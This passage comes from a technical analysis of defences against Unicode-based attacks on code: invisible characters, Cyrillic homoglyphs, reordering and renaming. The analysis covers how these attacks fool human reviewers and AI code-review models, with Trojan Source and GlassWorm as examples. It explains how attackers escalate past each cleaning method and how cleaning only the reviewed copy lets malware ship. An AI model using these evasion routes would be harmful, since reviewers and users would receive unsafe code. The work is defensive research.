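| Invisible characters | 40 | 0 | 40 |
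| Deletions | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Reordering | 2 to 42 | 0 to 40 | 2 to 42 |
| Cyrillic homoglyphs | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Full-width letters | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Renaming | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Removal would also eliminate a 100% budget of invisible characters. If a study attacked a system that cleans its input this way, a perfect score would be evidence about the cleaning rather than the model. Normalization alone would leave both these characters and the Cyrillic letters in place, since the Cyrillic letters and their Latin lookalikes are separate characters in Unicode.

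Removing the control characters does not always restore the original. In the deletion attack, removal takes out the 40 backspaces but leaves the 40 extra letters visible. A reordered passage appears backwards. Both changes become smaller but much easier to see.

Unicode's security standard matches look-alike names by converting each one to a "skeleton", in which a Cyrillic `а` becomes a Latin `a`. It treats two names with the same skeleton as confusable. The skeleton is meant only for comparisons. It also turns the ordinary letter `m` into `rn`, so a tool that saved the result would rewrite `max` as `rnax`.

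None of these methods stops a renamed variable. An attacker who knows that a system removes invisible characters can switch to homoglyphs, and if the system also checks for those, to renaming variables. With each switch, a reviewer is more likely to notice the change.

Cleaning also affects the two real-world attacks differently. Removing the control characters from a Trojan Source file makes the code display in the order that the compiler reads it, so the reviewer can see the missing check, but the program is still unsafe. Removing the variation selectors from a GlassWorm file leaves the string empty and disables the malware. But if a system cleans only the copy that a model reviews, the model receives a harmless empty string while users install a file that still contains the malware. A safer system would also clean the published file, or reject it.

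### Legitimate text in other scripts

The main objection to deleting invisible characters is that people need many of them. Persian spelling uses U+200C to keep certain letters from joining. Many emoji are several characters joined by U+200D, and variation selectors distinguish forms of Chinese characters that occur in Japanese names. Hebrew and Arabic writers sometimes need bidirectional control characters to display a comment correctly. Deleting all of these would make some text wrong or hard to read, and deleting them inside a string would change what the program prints.

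Warnings do less harm than deletion, but people learn to ignore them when false alarms are frequent. In *Bug Report*, osep_redmine (2023) describes how an ordinary no-break space in a footnote triggered a Bitbucket warning about malicious characters. In *VSCode unicode characters highlight box*, Halonen (2024) advises other users of the proof language Lean to turn off the Visual Studio Code feature that put orange boxes around common mathematical symbols. Turning it off also removes the warning about a Cyrillic letter in a name.

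A large scan from 2021 suggests that false alarms need not be common. GitHub searched more than a billion commits (recorded changes to code) for unclosed control characters in comments and strings, and found 7,444 matches, or fewer than one per 130,000 commits. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the matches to be false positives. Some of these came from text in right-to-left languages, so the burden of false alarms would fall unevenly.

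Narrower rules can spare more legitimate text. Boucher and Anderson suggest banning only unclosed control characters, which would allow a Hebrew comment that closes them properly. In March 2026, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposed a similarly narrow rule for variation selectors in Unicode 18.0. A legitimate selector modifies the character before it, whereas GlassWorm needs long runs of selectors, so a tool that flagged only the runs would not flag emoji or Japanese names.

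curl took a stricter approach. An automatic check now rejects any character outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols, unless the character or the file is on a list of exceptions. This catches look-alikes as well as invisible characters, and it cost little because most of curl's files contained only ASCII already. A project with comments in Arabic would have to exempt so many files that the check would protect very little.

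For such projects, changing the display may be better than changing the text. Debian points to HL4, a rule in Unicode's bidirectional standard that lets an editor reorder each part of a line separately. If the editor treats every comment and string as its own part, Arabic inside a comment displays correctly, but no control character can make the comment look like code. This protects human readers from Trojan Source without deleting anything, though it does not help with homoglyphs. A model that reads the stored file would still receive every character the attacker inserted.
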